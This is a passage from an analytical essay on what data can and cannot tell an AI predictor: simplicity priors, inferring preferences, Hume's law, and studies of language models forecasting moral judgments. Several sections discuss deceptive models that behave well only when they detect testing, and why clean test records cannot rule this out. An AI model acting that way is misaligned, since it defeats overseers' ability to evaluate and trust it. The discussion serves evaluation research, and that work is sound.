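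But the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose hypothesis A takes 100 bits and hypothesis B takes 110. A language with a short built-in word for some concept in B might cut B to 90 bits and leave A at 100. The odds would then be 1,024:1 in favour of B. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that switching between two languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Which languages count as reasonable is still an open problem.

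If hypotheses make different predictions, enough evidence will overcome any fixed advantage that one gets from having a shorter description. If they make the same predictions, the evidence can't change their relative probabilities, so that advantage remains. Bengio and colleagues would allow descriptions in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and the same hypothesis can be much longer in one than in another. "The model wants approval" is very short in English, but nobody knows how to write it as a short program.

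### Wanting to win or wanting to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann study a case that matters for alignment because many proposals depend on an AI system using people's behavior to infer what they want. A father who loses to his daughter at chess every week may want to win but choose his moves badly, or he may want to lose and choose them well.

They represent a person's preferences as a reward function R, and how the person turns preferences into actions, including every bias and mistake, as a planner p. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They prove that for any behaviour and any preferences, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, since a planner can ignore the preferences and always produce that behaviour. They also assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer wouldn't help. Offering the father $1,000 to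 win wouldn't help either, because a planner that always acts against his preferences could explain whatever he did next.

You might expect simplicity to rule out such strange planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours them. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. These three explanations are barely longer:

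- The father wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid everything he does, and he is perfectly irrational.

A realistic account of his goals and errors is probably much longer, because it has to specify his biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But they show that adding one minus sign to the preferences and another to the planner reverses the goals in a realistic account. Two minus signs take very few bits, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

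People still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*. In the formula above, behaviour is f, preferences are g, and the normative assumptions supply p(g | f). A predictor could learn from human writing which assumptions people usually make, but it would need a further reason to adopt them.

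### A clean safety record

A new model might be well-behaved, it might be deceptive and misbehave only when it is sure nobody is testing it, or it might misbehave openly. If it passes every test, we can rule out the third hypothesis, because a model that misbehaved openly would certainly have failed one.

| Hypothesis | First analyst, before and after | Second analyst, before and after |
|---|---|---|
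| Well-behaved | 60% → 86% | 30% → 43% |
| Deceptive | 10% → 14% | 40% → 57% |
| Misbehaves openly | 30% → 0% | 30% → 0% |

The tests ruled out open misbehaviour and more than halved the first analyst's overall probability that something is wrong with the model. But both analysts now think deception is more likely. The odds between the two remaining hypotheses are still 6:1 for the first analyst and 3:4 for the second.

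*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this argument. If a model can act differently when it detects signs of testing, then passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it belongs to the class of models that would pass them. That class may include both a model that schemes and one that has merely overfitted to the test format, and we can't tell from the results which of them was tested. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim that a benchmark has verified a model's alignment. Santos-Grueiro still considers such tests valuable for finding failures, and argues that verifying alignment would take information beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

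Researchers might get some evidence by finding and suppressing the internal activity by which the model represents that it is being tested. If a deceptive model would then misbehave in half of all trials and a well-behaved one never would, five trials without misbehaviour multiply the odds that the model is well-behaved by 2⁵, or 32. The first analyst's probability rises from 86% to 99.5%, and the second's from 43% to 96%.

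But a deceptive model might have another way of noticing tests. If there is a 20% chance of this, five clean trials multiply the odds by only about 4.4, and even unlimited trials would multiply them by no more than 5 in total. The second analyst would therefore never get above 79%. More trials can't overcome this limit because they don't test whether the suppression worked. Researchers could test that separately on models they had trained to deceive.

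Other questions would stay open with any data:

| Rival hypotheses | What would separate them |
|---|---|
| A model is well-behaved, or it misbehaves only when nobody is testing it | Tests it can't tell from real use, interventions on its internals, or monitoring of real use |
| A model that a company has since deleted was deceptive, or it wasn't | Surviving logs or copies, if there are any |
| The father wants to win, or he wants to lose | Brain measurements might help, but only with an assumption about which activity counts as wanting |
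| A thermostat is an agent, or it isn't | Nothing, if people already agree on what it does; they need a definition |
| An object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, or the reverse | Nothing |

The last example, from Bengio and colleagues, is a pair of causal models that their framework can't distinguish. This is harmless because nobody needs to choose between the two models. The question about the deleted model has a definite answer, but that answer may be lost. Data may also be unable to settle moral claims, though philosophers disagree about why.

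### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 seems to say that priors don't matter in the end. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, explains it. In the theorem, two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Both can then be certain that their probabilities for everything they might observe in the future will eventually become almost identical.

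Parmigiani (2012) summarises the result in slides for a talk, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". This is true of their forecasts of the data, but not always of their beliefs about which hypothesis is true. The analysts who started at 7:3 and 2:8 agreed on every forecast from the beginning, and no amount of data will make them agree about the hypotheses.

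Forecasts can also converge too late. If a deceptive model is waiting for an event that will happen once, ten years from now, two analysts could disagree until then about what the model will do, and their forecasts would converge only after it had acted.

Bengio and colleagues promise accurate true-or-false judgments only on statements that the data decide, and they say that most statements aren't like this. For the rest, including statements about intentions, they claim only that the predictor can place the posterior within an interval. For example, if the predictor's error is at most two percentage points and it answers 15%, the posterior must be below 20%. Even this claim assumes that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask.

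Both claims concern how closely the predictor matches the posterior, but the posterior can itself be wrong. Suppose the model is deceptive, the exact posterior probability of deception is the first analyst's 14%, and the predictor answers 15%. By the paper's standard, the predictor is accurate to within one percentage point. But an overseer who acted on its answer would be relying mostly on the 6:1 odds in the prior.

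The safety theorem has the same limit, because it also uses the posterior to measure how much harm a predictor would cause. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards from the posterior. They expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms that could carry out a difficult harmful plan, which supports their argument that dangerous predictors are rare. But the same prior would also lower the probability of deception for a real deceiver with a clean record. If the deceptive explanation took 20 more bits to describe than the innocent one, its probability would be about one in a million, and a guardrail that matched the posterior perfectly would treat the model as safe.

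### Reporting a range

A simple way to detect a prior-dominated answer is to change the prior and see whether the answer changes with it. Here the data favour the claim about cheating by 1,000 to 1 and don't bear on the claim about deception at all:

| Prior probability | Posterior: this training method increases cheating | Posterior: this model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.1% | 5% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 20% |
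| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Range to report | 98% to 99.9% | 5% to 50% |

A wide range might only mean that the data are still scarce. To find out, a researcher can simulate a much larger dataset of the same kind under each hypothesis and calculate the range again. If the range shrinks, the laboratory should collect more data; otherwise, it needs a different kind of experiment.

This test would take a lot of computation with the Scientist AI design, because training aims at the posterior for one particular prior and a new prior would mean training again. A user could get much of the benefit by instead asking how probable a clean record would be if a new model were deceptive, and how probable if it were well-behaved. If the answers are about equal, a clean record can't distinguish the two cases, and any probability of deception comes from something other than that record. These answers still depend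 partly on the prior, because the predictor has to judge what kinds of deceptive model are likely.

The range also depends on which priors the researcher is willing to consider. If every prior is allowed, the range for deception is 0% to 100%, which is uninformative. The share of harmful actions in the company's logs, however, must lie between 1.6% and 21.6% whatever anyone assumes about the unreadable actions. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models* shows how to estimate such limits without putting a prior on the unidentified quantity. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) contrasts this approach with adding prior information to get a more precise answer. Statisticians add such information when, for example, they assume that experts make independent errors, which lets them estimate each expert's reliability without knowing the right answers.

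A range may be enough to make a decision. A company that would tolerate up to 25% harmful actions in a low-stakes test could go ahead, and one that would tolerate only 1% should stop. A company with a limit of 10% would have to find a way to read the remaining logs.

### Is simplicity a good enough reason?

Defenders of a simplicity prior can reply that an answer that depends mostly on the prior isn't necessarily arbitrary. "The sun will keep rising" and "the sun will keep rising until next Tuesday" fit every observation so far, yet a predictor that gave them even odds would be useless. Scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit their data, and no one could forecast anything without some such preference. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to favour facts because one fact can compactly explain many separate reports.

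This argument is strong for forecasts. People have seen many regularities continue, so they have evidence that simple theories tend to predict well, and future outcomes will provide more. Questions whose answers are never observed have no such track record. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also shows that favoring simplicity can lead to explanations that almost nobody would accept.

The choice of language also matters less when one theory is much shorter than the other. If the length of any description differs by at most 50 bits between two languages, switching languages can't reverse a difference of more than 100 bits between two theories. A theory that is thousands of bits shorter than its rival will probably stay shorter in any language a scientist would use, but a ten-bit advantage could easily disappear.

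Simplicity could count for or against the hypothesis that the model is deceptive, depending on how we measure description length. A deceptive model needs extra machinery to recognise tests, which lengthens its description. But its goal could be very simple, whereas a full description of what its developers want might be very long.

Evidence from other models would be a better basis for the prior. If researchers examined the internals of 200 models with clean records and found that 4 were deceptive, a laboratory could start from 2% for the next one. It would still have to assume that the new model resembles those 200, and that assumption is weaker if the new model is much more capable.

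## Can facts about the world tell a predictor what ought to be done?

Whether a model is deceptive is a fact about that model, even if nobody has the data to establish it. It is less clear what kind of fact, if any, would make it true that an AI system *ought* to do something.

One of the sample claims at the start was that an AI system ought to refuse a lawful instruction from its owner when obeying would seriously injure a third party. In practice, obeying usually only risks injury. Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and the owner lawfully orders it to skip a maintenance shutdown. Obeying creates a 2% chance that a leak will seriously injure a neighbour, while refusing loses the owner $50,000. A predictor could be very helpful in estimating both numbers. But two people could accept them and still disagree about whether the system ought to refuse, because one of them thinks such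 decisions belong to the owner.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case, then suddenly switch to statements that are all connected with "an ought, or an ought not". He argued that an "ought" expresses something new, so these writers should explain how they deduced it from statements about what is. *Hume's law* is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

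### Tea and New Zealanders

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to the claim that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. If tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one half of it is.

If that conclusion is normative, Prior has derived a normative statement from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, and deduce that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So one of the two arguments breaks Hume's law, however we classify the "either–or" statement.

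Neither argument gives anyone a reason to shoot New Zealanders, so philosophers have tried to state Hume's law in a way that explains what went wrong. Charles Pigden discusses the tea argument in his 2025 review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He notes that the argument would be just as valid if its conclusion were about praising and pampering New Zealanders instead of shooting them. In Pigden's version of the law, an expression that is missing from a valid argument's premises can appear in its conclusion only if replacing it with another would leave the argument valid. The law also applies outside morality, so you can't derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

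Pigden's rule works only if "ought" and "possible" are not part of logic. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the descriptive premise "the plant can't shut down within a minute" entails the normative conclusion "it is not the case that the plant ought to shut down within a minute". Pigden has to deny that this argument is logically valid. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, accepts the argument and builds an exception into the law.

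She starts with a set of possible worlds, some of which count as *superb*. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in every superb world. A sentence is normative if we could turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds count as superb. For example, "the system ought to refuse" is true if the plant's system refuses the order in every superb world, and false if it obeys in all of them. "Obeying carries a 2% risk" isn't normative, because changing which worlds count as superb doesn't affect whether it is true.

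Russell proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if they guarantee it no matter which worlds count as superb. Suppose the premises are true, and the conclusion would be false for some choice of superb worlds. Switching to that choice leaves the premises true, because they are descriptive. The premises can then be true while the conclusion is false, so they don't entail it.

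The exception covers Prior's first argument, since the fact about tea makes the "either–or" statement true whatever ought to happen to New Zealanders. In his second argument, the premises taken together are already normative. The exception also covers the plant, because if no possible world contains a one-minute shutdown, then no superb world does. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) had used a similar case, in which "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", to argue that Hume's law is false if it allows no exceptions.

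These exceptions would hardly help someone overseeing the plant. They hold regardless of what anyone values, so they can rule out an impossible option but can't show that the system should refuse rather than obey when it could do either.

### From proof to probability

A predictor doesn't need a proof, though. Russell argues in *Barriers to entailment* (2023) that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for less controversial barriers, such as the one between the past and the future. Forecasters still use the past to predict the future every day. No record of past mornings entails that the sun will rise tomorrow, but a predictor can reasonably give that a probability close to 100%.

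Forecasters can predict the future from past facts because they assume that the future will resemble the past in certain ways, and they find out later whether they were right. A predictor also needs assumptions to infer values from facts, but no later observation seems to test them.

Suppose the predictor assigns a 60% probability to a protective moral standard for the plant and 40% to a deferential one. Under the protective standard, an AI system ought to refuse any order that carries more than a 1% risk of seriously injuring an outsider. Under the deferential standard, it ought to obey any lawful order. Given its current evidence about the plant, the predictor assigns a 50% probability to the risk being above 1%. The probability that the system ought to refuse is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

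If engineers inspect the pipes and the chance that the risk is above 1% rises to 99%, the probability that the system ought to refuse rises to about 59%. More inspections can't push it above 60%, the probability the predictor initially gave the protective standard. If the predictor had started with 20% on that standard, the same inspections would leave the probability that the system ought to refuse at about 20%. The link between the risk and what the system ought to do comes from the prior, as with the other quantities that data can't identify.

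The predictor learned a lot about the pipes from the inspections, but nothing about which standard is right. The inspections could provide evidence about that only if the two standards implied different predictions about something observable, and whether moral claims ever do that depends on what those claims are about.

### What philosophers think moral claims are

*Metaethics* is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Bengio and colleagues cite on this point, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% toward anti-realism. A more detailed question, which about 1,000 of them answered, divided them further:

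| View | What "the system ought to refuse" is | What a predictor could do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | A claim about a natural fact, perhaps one about suffering | Learn the answer from data, if it knows which natural fact matters | 32% |
| Non-naturalist realism | A claim about a fact that science can't measure | Weigh people's moral intuitions, if these track the facts | 27% |
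| Constructivism | A claim about what suitable people would agree to | Forecast the agreement, once someone has defined "suitable" | 21% |
| Expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism | An expression of an attitude | Nothing, because there is no truth value to predict | 11% |
| Error theory | An attempt to state a kind of fact that doesn't exist | Answer 0% | 5% |

Naturalist realism is the most promising view for a predictor. If wrongness is a natural property, just as water is H₂O, then pipe inspections and medical records might be direct evidence about it. But someone has to work out which property it is. One naturalist might say that an act is wrong if it lowers total wellbeing, and another that it is wrong if it breaks a rule that benefits everyone. They could agree about every inspection and medical record, so those data wouldn't settle which of them is right.

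Most non-naturalists hold that moral facts are real but have no effects that instruments could detect, and that people learn about them by reflecting. On this view, records of what people conclude on reflection would be evidence about moral facts, but only if the predictor's prior already treated reflection as a reliable guide to them.

Error theory holds that nothing is morally right or wrong, so "the system ought to refuse" and "the system ought to obey" are both false. If a predictor gives error theory a 5% probability, it can't give more than 95% to any claim that something is wrong, so it has to give at least 5% to "torturing a prisoner for fun is not wrong". A user might take this for a small chance that such torture is acceptable, when it is only a chance that the word "wrong" doesn't apply to anything.

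For a non-cognitivist, "torture is wrong" works more like "down with torture". On this view, the Scientist AI design would have to treat it like "Red is the best color", as a sentence with no probability. Some non-cognitivists call moral claims true, but they mean little more than that they agree with them, which doesn't give a predictor anything extra to look for. On a separate question, 21% of the philosophers favoured non-cognitivism and 69% thought moral judgments can be true or false.

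A predictor shouldn't adopt these shares as its probabilities. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of them work in the English-speaking analytic tradition. The organisers don't present the results as a guide to the truth, because they aren't sure that philosophy converges on it. Support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points among those who had also answered in 2009. Even the principle that "ought" implies "can" is disputed, with 63% accepting it and 28% rejecting it.

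### Do moral facts explain anything?

Hume's law doesn't rule out learning moral facts the way scientists learn about particles they can't see, by finding the best explanation for what they observe. *in defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Russell's result leaves realists with roughly this method. The Scientist AI predictor is also supposed to work this way, favouring latent claims that compactly explain its records.

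Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that the method fails for morality. He compared a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," with someone who turns a corner, sees youths set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. We need to mention the proton to explain the physicist's thought. We explain the other person's thought by mentioning the youths, the fire, and that person's upbringing and psychology, and adding that the act really was wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more.

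Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people use moral facts in explanations all the time. For instance, historians have partly explained why strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did by pointing out that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms. Sturgeon also asked whether the observer would still have thought the act was wrong if it hadn't been. For it not to be wrong, the youths would have had to be doing something quite different, such as feeding the cat, and then the observer wouldn't have thought it was wrong. So the wrongness seems to affect what the observer thinks.

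Harman's side can answer that this test is too easy to pass. If a steam train had produced no smoke, its fire would have been out and it wouldn't have moved, but the smoke doesn't pull the train. Similarly, the youths' cruelty and the cat's pain might be the whole explanation, with wrongness accompanying them but explaining nothing. Sturgeon would say that wrongness consists of natural features like these, and so has their effects. This is a good reply if naturalist realism is true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

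The dispute matters for the Scientist AI design, whose Explainer has to propose "x is true" whenever someone asserts x. If the dataset records that someone wrote "burning cats is wrong", the predictor has to consider whether that is true, but the rule can't ensure that the claim explains anything.

Suppose adding a moral claim to a causal model makes it 20 bits longer. If Harman is right, the claim doesn't make any of the records more probable, so the model with the claim stays about a million times less probable than the same model without it. If Sturgeon is right, a single moral fact might help explain so many reports that the model could describe them in 50 fewer bits. That would save 30 bits overall, making the model with the claim about a billion times more probable than the one without it.

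A model that doesn't need the claim that burning cats is wrong can leave it out without implying that burning cats is fine. If someone asked how probable the claim is, the predictor would still have to give a number, which would come from its prior.

Bengio and colleagues store "torture is wrong" only as something a person said, which keeps them neutral on whether it can be true. But the rule about "x is true" applies only to claims that can be true or false, so whoever builds the pipeline has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is such a claim, a question on which cognitivists and non-cognitivists disagree.

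Even if the pipeline accepts moral claims, it is unclear what meaning the predictor would give them. Bengio and colleagues expect a latent claim to get its meaning from all the observations it helps explain. Those observations include laboratory measurements when the claim is that a compound is toxic, but are mostly records of people's opinions when the claim is that something is wrong. The predictor might therefore learn to use "x is wrong" to mean roughly "most people in these records condemn x", and end up forecasting moral opinion.

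In principle, researchers could test this by training a predictor only on text from before 1700 and asking it whether slavery is wrong. A low probability would suggest that it had absorbed the opinions of the time. A high probability would be more impressive, but it might only mean that the predictor uses "wrong" for whatever causes great suffering. People who already think slavery is wrong because of the suffering it causes would call that a success, while others would say the predictor had learned about something other than wrongness.

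### What LawZero leaves to people

Bengio and colleagues compare their system to human scientists, who also have no guarantee of converging on moral truth. Their argument for the system's accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value, such as the claim that a certain person called torture wrong.

They also leave it to people to define harm for the guardrail, and call getting that definition right a "very difficult normative question". In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, the harmful event is severe mental-health harm to some number of initially healthy users. Somebody has to decide what counts as severe, how many users must be harmed, and how much added risk to allow for each answer and for the whole deployment.

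The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which is reasonable when the question is how to make a toxin. But if a doctor urgently needs to know how to treat an overdose, withholding the answer could kill the patient. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

The predictor can help when a definition is vague. Suppose "severe harm" could mean either a hospital admission or any lasting loss of the ability to work, and the predictor assigns these readings equal probability. Releasing an answer would raise the probability of an admission from 1% to 1.2%, and of a lasting loss of the ability to work from 2% to 5%. Averaged over the two readings, the probability of severe harm rises from 1.5% to 3.1%, which roughly doubles the odds. A guardrail that withholds answers if they raise the odds of severe harm by half or more would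 therefore withhold this one, although it would release it if "severe harm" definitely meant an admission. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous term, but it only covers harms that somebody's words could plausibly refer to.

### Refusing the order at the chemical plant

Even if a predictor can't determine whether the plant's system ought to refuse the order, it can answer the conditional question of which option better serves a given aim. This is an ordinary empirical question once someone has stated the aim precisely. Suppose for now that refusing would remove the 2% risk entirely.

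- If the aim is to prevent as many serious injuries as possible, the system should refuse.
- If the aim is to make the owner as much money as the law allows, and an injury would cost the owner $1 million in compensation, the system should obey. The expected compensation is only $20,000, and refusing costs $50,000.
- If the aim is to balance injuries against money, the system should refuse if preventing one serious injury is worth more than $50,000 / 0.02, or $2.5 million.

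Better facts can sometimes end an argument about what to do without anyone changing their values. With a break-even figure of $2.5 million, someone who would spend up to $5 million to prevent a serious injury would want the system to refuse, and someone who would spend only $1 million would want it to obey. But if the predictor found that the real risk was 0.5%, the break-even figure would be $10 million and both would want it to obey. At a risk of 10%, it would be $500,000 and both would want it to refuse.

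A predictor can also check the factual premises of moral arguments. A critic might argue that refusing would backfire because the owner would replace the system with one that has no safeguards. Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that the owner would do this, and a 10% chance that the replacement would then cause a serious injury. The risk of injury from refusing is now 3%, compared with 2% from obeying. Someone who cares only about preventing injuries should therefore want the system to obey, which is the opposite of the first answer above.

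Finally, a predictor can help people find out whether their judgments are consistent. Suppose the company accepts the original figures, weighs injuries against money, and decides that the system should refuse. Then preventing a serious injury is worth at least $2.5 million to it. But at another site, it lets the same kind of system accept a 1% risk of the same injury to save $10,000, which implies that preventing one is worth at most $1 million. No single value fits both policies. The company might have a good reason to treat the sites differently, for example if the people at risk at the other site are workers who agreed to it. Otherwise it should change one of the policies, though the inconsistency doesn't show which one. Consistency also doesn't make a policy acceptable, since a company that valued every injury at $100 would pass the same check.

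Some people would reject the whole calculation, perhaps because they think the neighbours have a right not to face this risk without their consent, however much money is at stake. A predictor could still estimate how likely it is that the neighbours know about the risk and have agreed to it.

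## How well do language models predict moral judgments and survey answers?

A predictor can forecast how many people would say the chemical plant's system ought to refuse the order, even if it can't determine whether they would be right. Such a forecast is a *proxy*, a checkable quantity that stands in for a question nobody can check. A survey would show whether the forecast was accurate, but even an accurate forecast wouldn't settle the moral question, since most people could be wrong. Researchers have tested language models on many forecasts of this kind.

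### A correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with people's average ratings. The scenarios came from five psychology papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5 was first given another 16 scenarios as examples. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together.

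Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised the scenarios, and described their overall result as just one anecdote. They suspected that moral judgments are unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features, such as whether someone acted intentionally and whether the victim was vulnerable. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. For example, it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

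Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed but the text looked much the same. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions. Here are some of the average ratings, before and after the change:

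| Original scenario | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | "shame" to "shave" | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and trying to locate its owner | "owner" to "key" | +3.4 → −0.5 | +3.6 → +3.7 |

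The four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original 30 scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.2 points between the two versions, and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4.

A model can score very well overall and still fail like this. Suppose people rate 20 good deeds at +3 and 20 bad deeds at −3, and a model gives the same ratings. A researcher then rewords one good deed so that people rate it −3, but the model still rates it +3. The model is now wrong by six points on the reworded deed, yet its ratings still have a 0.95 correlation with people's across all 40 deeds.

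A high correlation is also easy to get when every scenario is clearly good or clearly bad, as the 30 original scenarios were. A rule that rated every good deed +3 and every bad deed −3 would have correlated at 0.99 with people's ratings of those scenarios, even though it doesn't distinguish a small kindness from a heroic rescue.

Schröder and colleagues chose their changes to expose this weakness, and some of the reworded scenarios are strange, such as closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in. A model might treat such a phrase as a misprint, although the instructions told both people and models that odd wording was not a mistake. The models are also old now. For two of them, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, ratings changed by about 1.2 points, so the failure varies between models and newer ones may do better. Centaur is a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 10 million human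 responses from psychology experiments, but it did no better than Llama on the reworded scenarios.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Correlation doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are the same size as people's. A model that doubled every human rating would correlate perfectly with those ratings but be wrong about every scenario people didn't rate at zero. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

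Researchers could correct a consistent exaggeration by fitting a formula to some human ratings. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a disagreement between models and people that such a formula wouldn't fix. They compared five models with 867 people who read about a physician whose colleague was billing for treatments without providing them. The physician either stayed silent or reported the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

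Most of the models, like people, rated the physician's character higher for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, but their ratings of the motives differed from people's. People in the smaller of the two groups were no more likely to see a wish to help others if they read about a physician who reported the fraud than if they read about one who stayed silent. All five models rated that wish higher in the physician who reported, by 0.7 to 3.5 points on a six-point scale. People saw more desire to harm the colleague in the physician who reported, while the models' ratings of that motive hardly changed or moved in different directions.

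The reasons matter if a laboratory wants to generalise from one forecast to another. A model might correctly forecast that people would approve of an AI system that reports its owner's fraud. But if it missed that people are suspicious of motives, it could be wrong about a system that stands to gain from reporting fraud.

### When a thousand answers are all the same

Moral questions usually divide people, and language models often miss the division. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gives the example of a trolley problem with three options. Of the bilingual students who had answered it, 27% chose to push a man onto the track, 34% to flip a switch, and 39% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose to flip the switch, which was not the students' most common answer.

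*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested models on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, and one gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 in place of the participants. They couldn't analyse six because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-3.5 reproduced the original result in three of the other eight.

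The same thing happened with the Moral Machine, a website that asked people in 230 countries and territories whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are more divided.

Part of the problem may be how researchers ask the questions. In many of these tests, a model plays a survey participant and researchers count its answers. If a model estimates that 60% of people would say yes but always gives the most likely answer, 100% of the simulated participants will say yes. Asking for the percentage directly might produce 60%. A Scientist AI predictor would have an advantage here because it would return a probability for a claim such as "a randomly chosen adult in this country would say yes".

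Training on real answers also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers on studies outside its training data. But Wu and Dreher cite a 2026 comparison of 15 models on seven major social surveys, which still found that the models' answers varied too little and poorly matched changes in opinion over time.

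Small changes in format can also alter a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected a model's moral choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments can't be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options biased the results. A model can therefore react to a change that people would ignore, as well as miss one that would affect their judgment, as in the reworded scenarios.

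### Predicting one person

The average answer of a thousand people is much easier to predict than any one person's answer. Suppose a predictor's forecasts miss each person's answer on a 100-point scale by about 20 points, in random directions. Most of these errors cancel out, and the predicted average will usually be within about a point of the true one. But errors shared by all the forecasts don't cancel. If the predictor overestimates each person's trust in AI companies by five points, the predicted average will be five points too high.

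No predictor could get every individual answer right, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a long-running US survey as each person would. The models were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*.

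Researchers often use this kind of repeat test to estimate the noise ceiling, but it can set the ceiling too low. Imagine someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A predictor that always gives the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so the maximum accuracy is 90%, not the 82% repeat rate. A model that scored 85% of the repeat rate would be right about 70% of the time, which is 77% of the maximum.

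Later work on *digital twins*, models that imitate particular people based on detailed information about them, has been less encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found only a modest correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The detailed information clearly helped, since the correlation was lower for less detailed personas (0.145) and empty ones (0.08).

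Another digital-twin study had reported a much higher correlation, but it measured something else. Suppose Ana and Ben rate how acceptable it is for an AI assistant to do three things, from 1 to 7:

| | Ana | Ben | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind its user of a deadline | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Report its user to the police | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Help its user build a weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both twins give the same ratings, and across the three questions those ratings correlate at 0.99 with Ana's and 0.98 with Ben's. These figures only show that the twins predict which actions most people dislike. Because their ratings are identical, the twins miss that Ana is more willing than Ben to let an assistant call the police. A correlation across people would measure how well the twins capture such differences.

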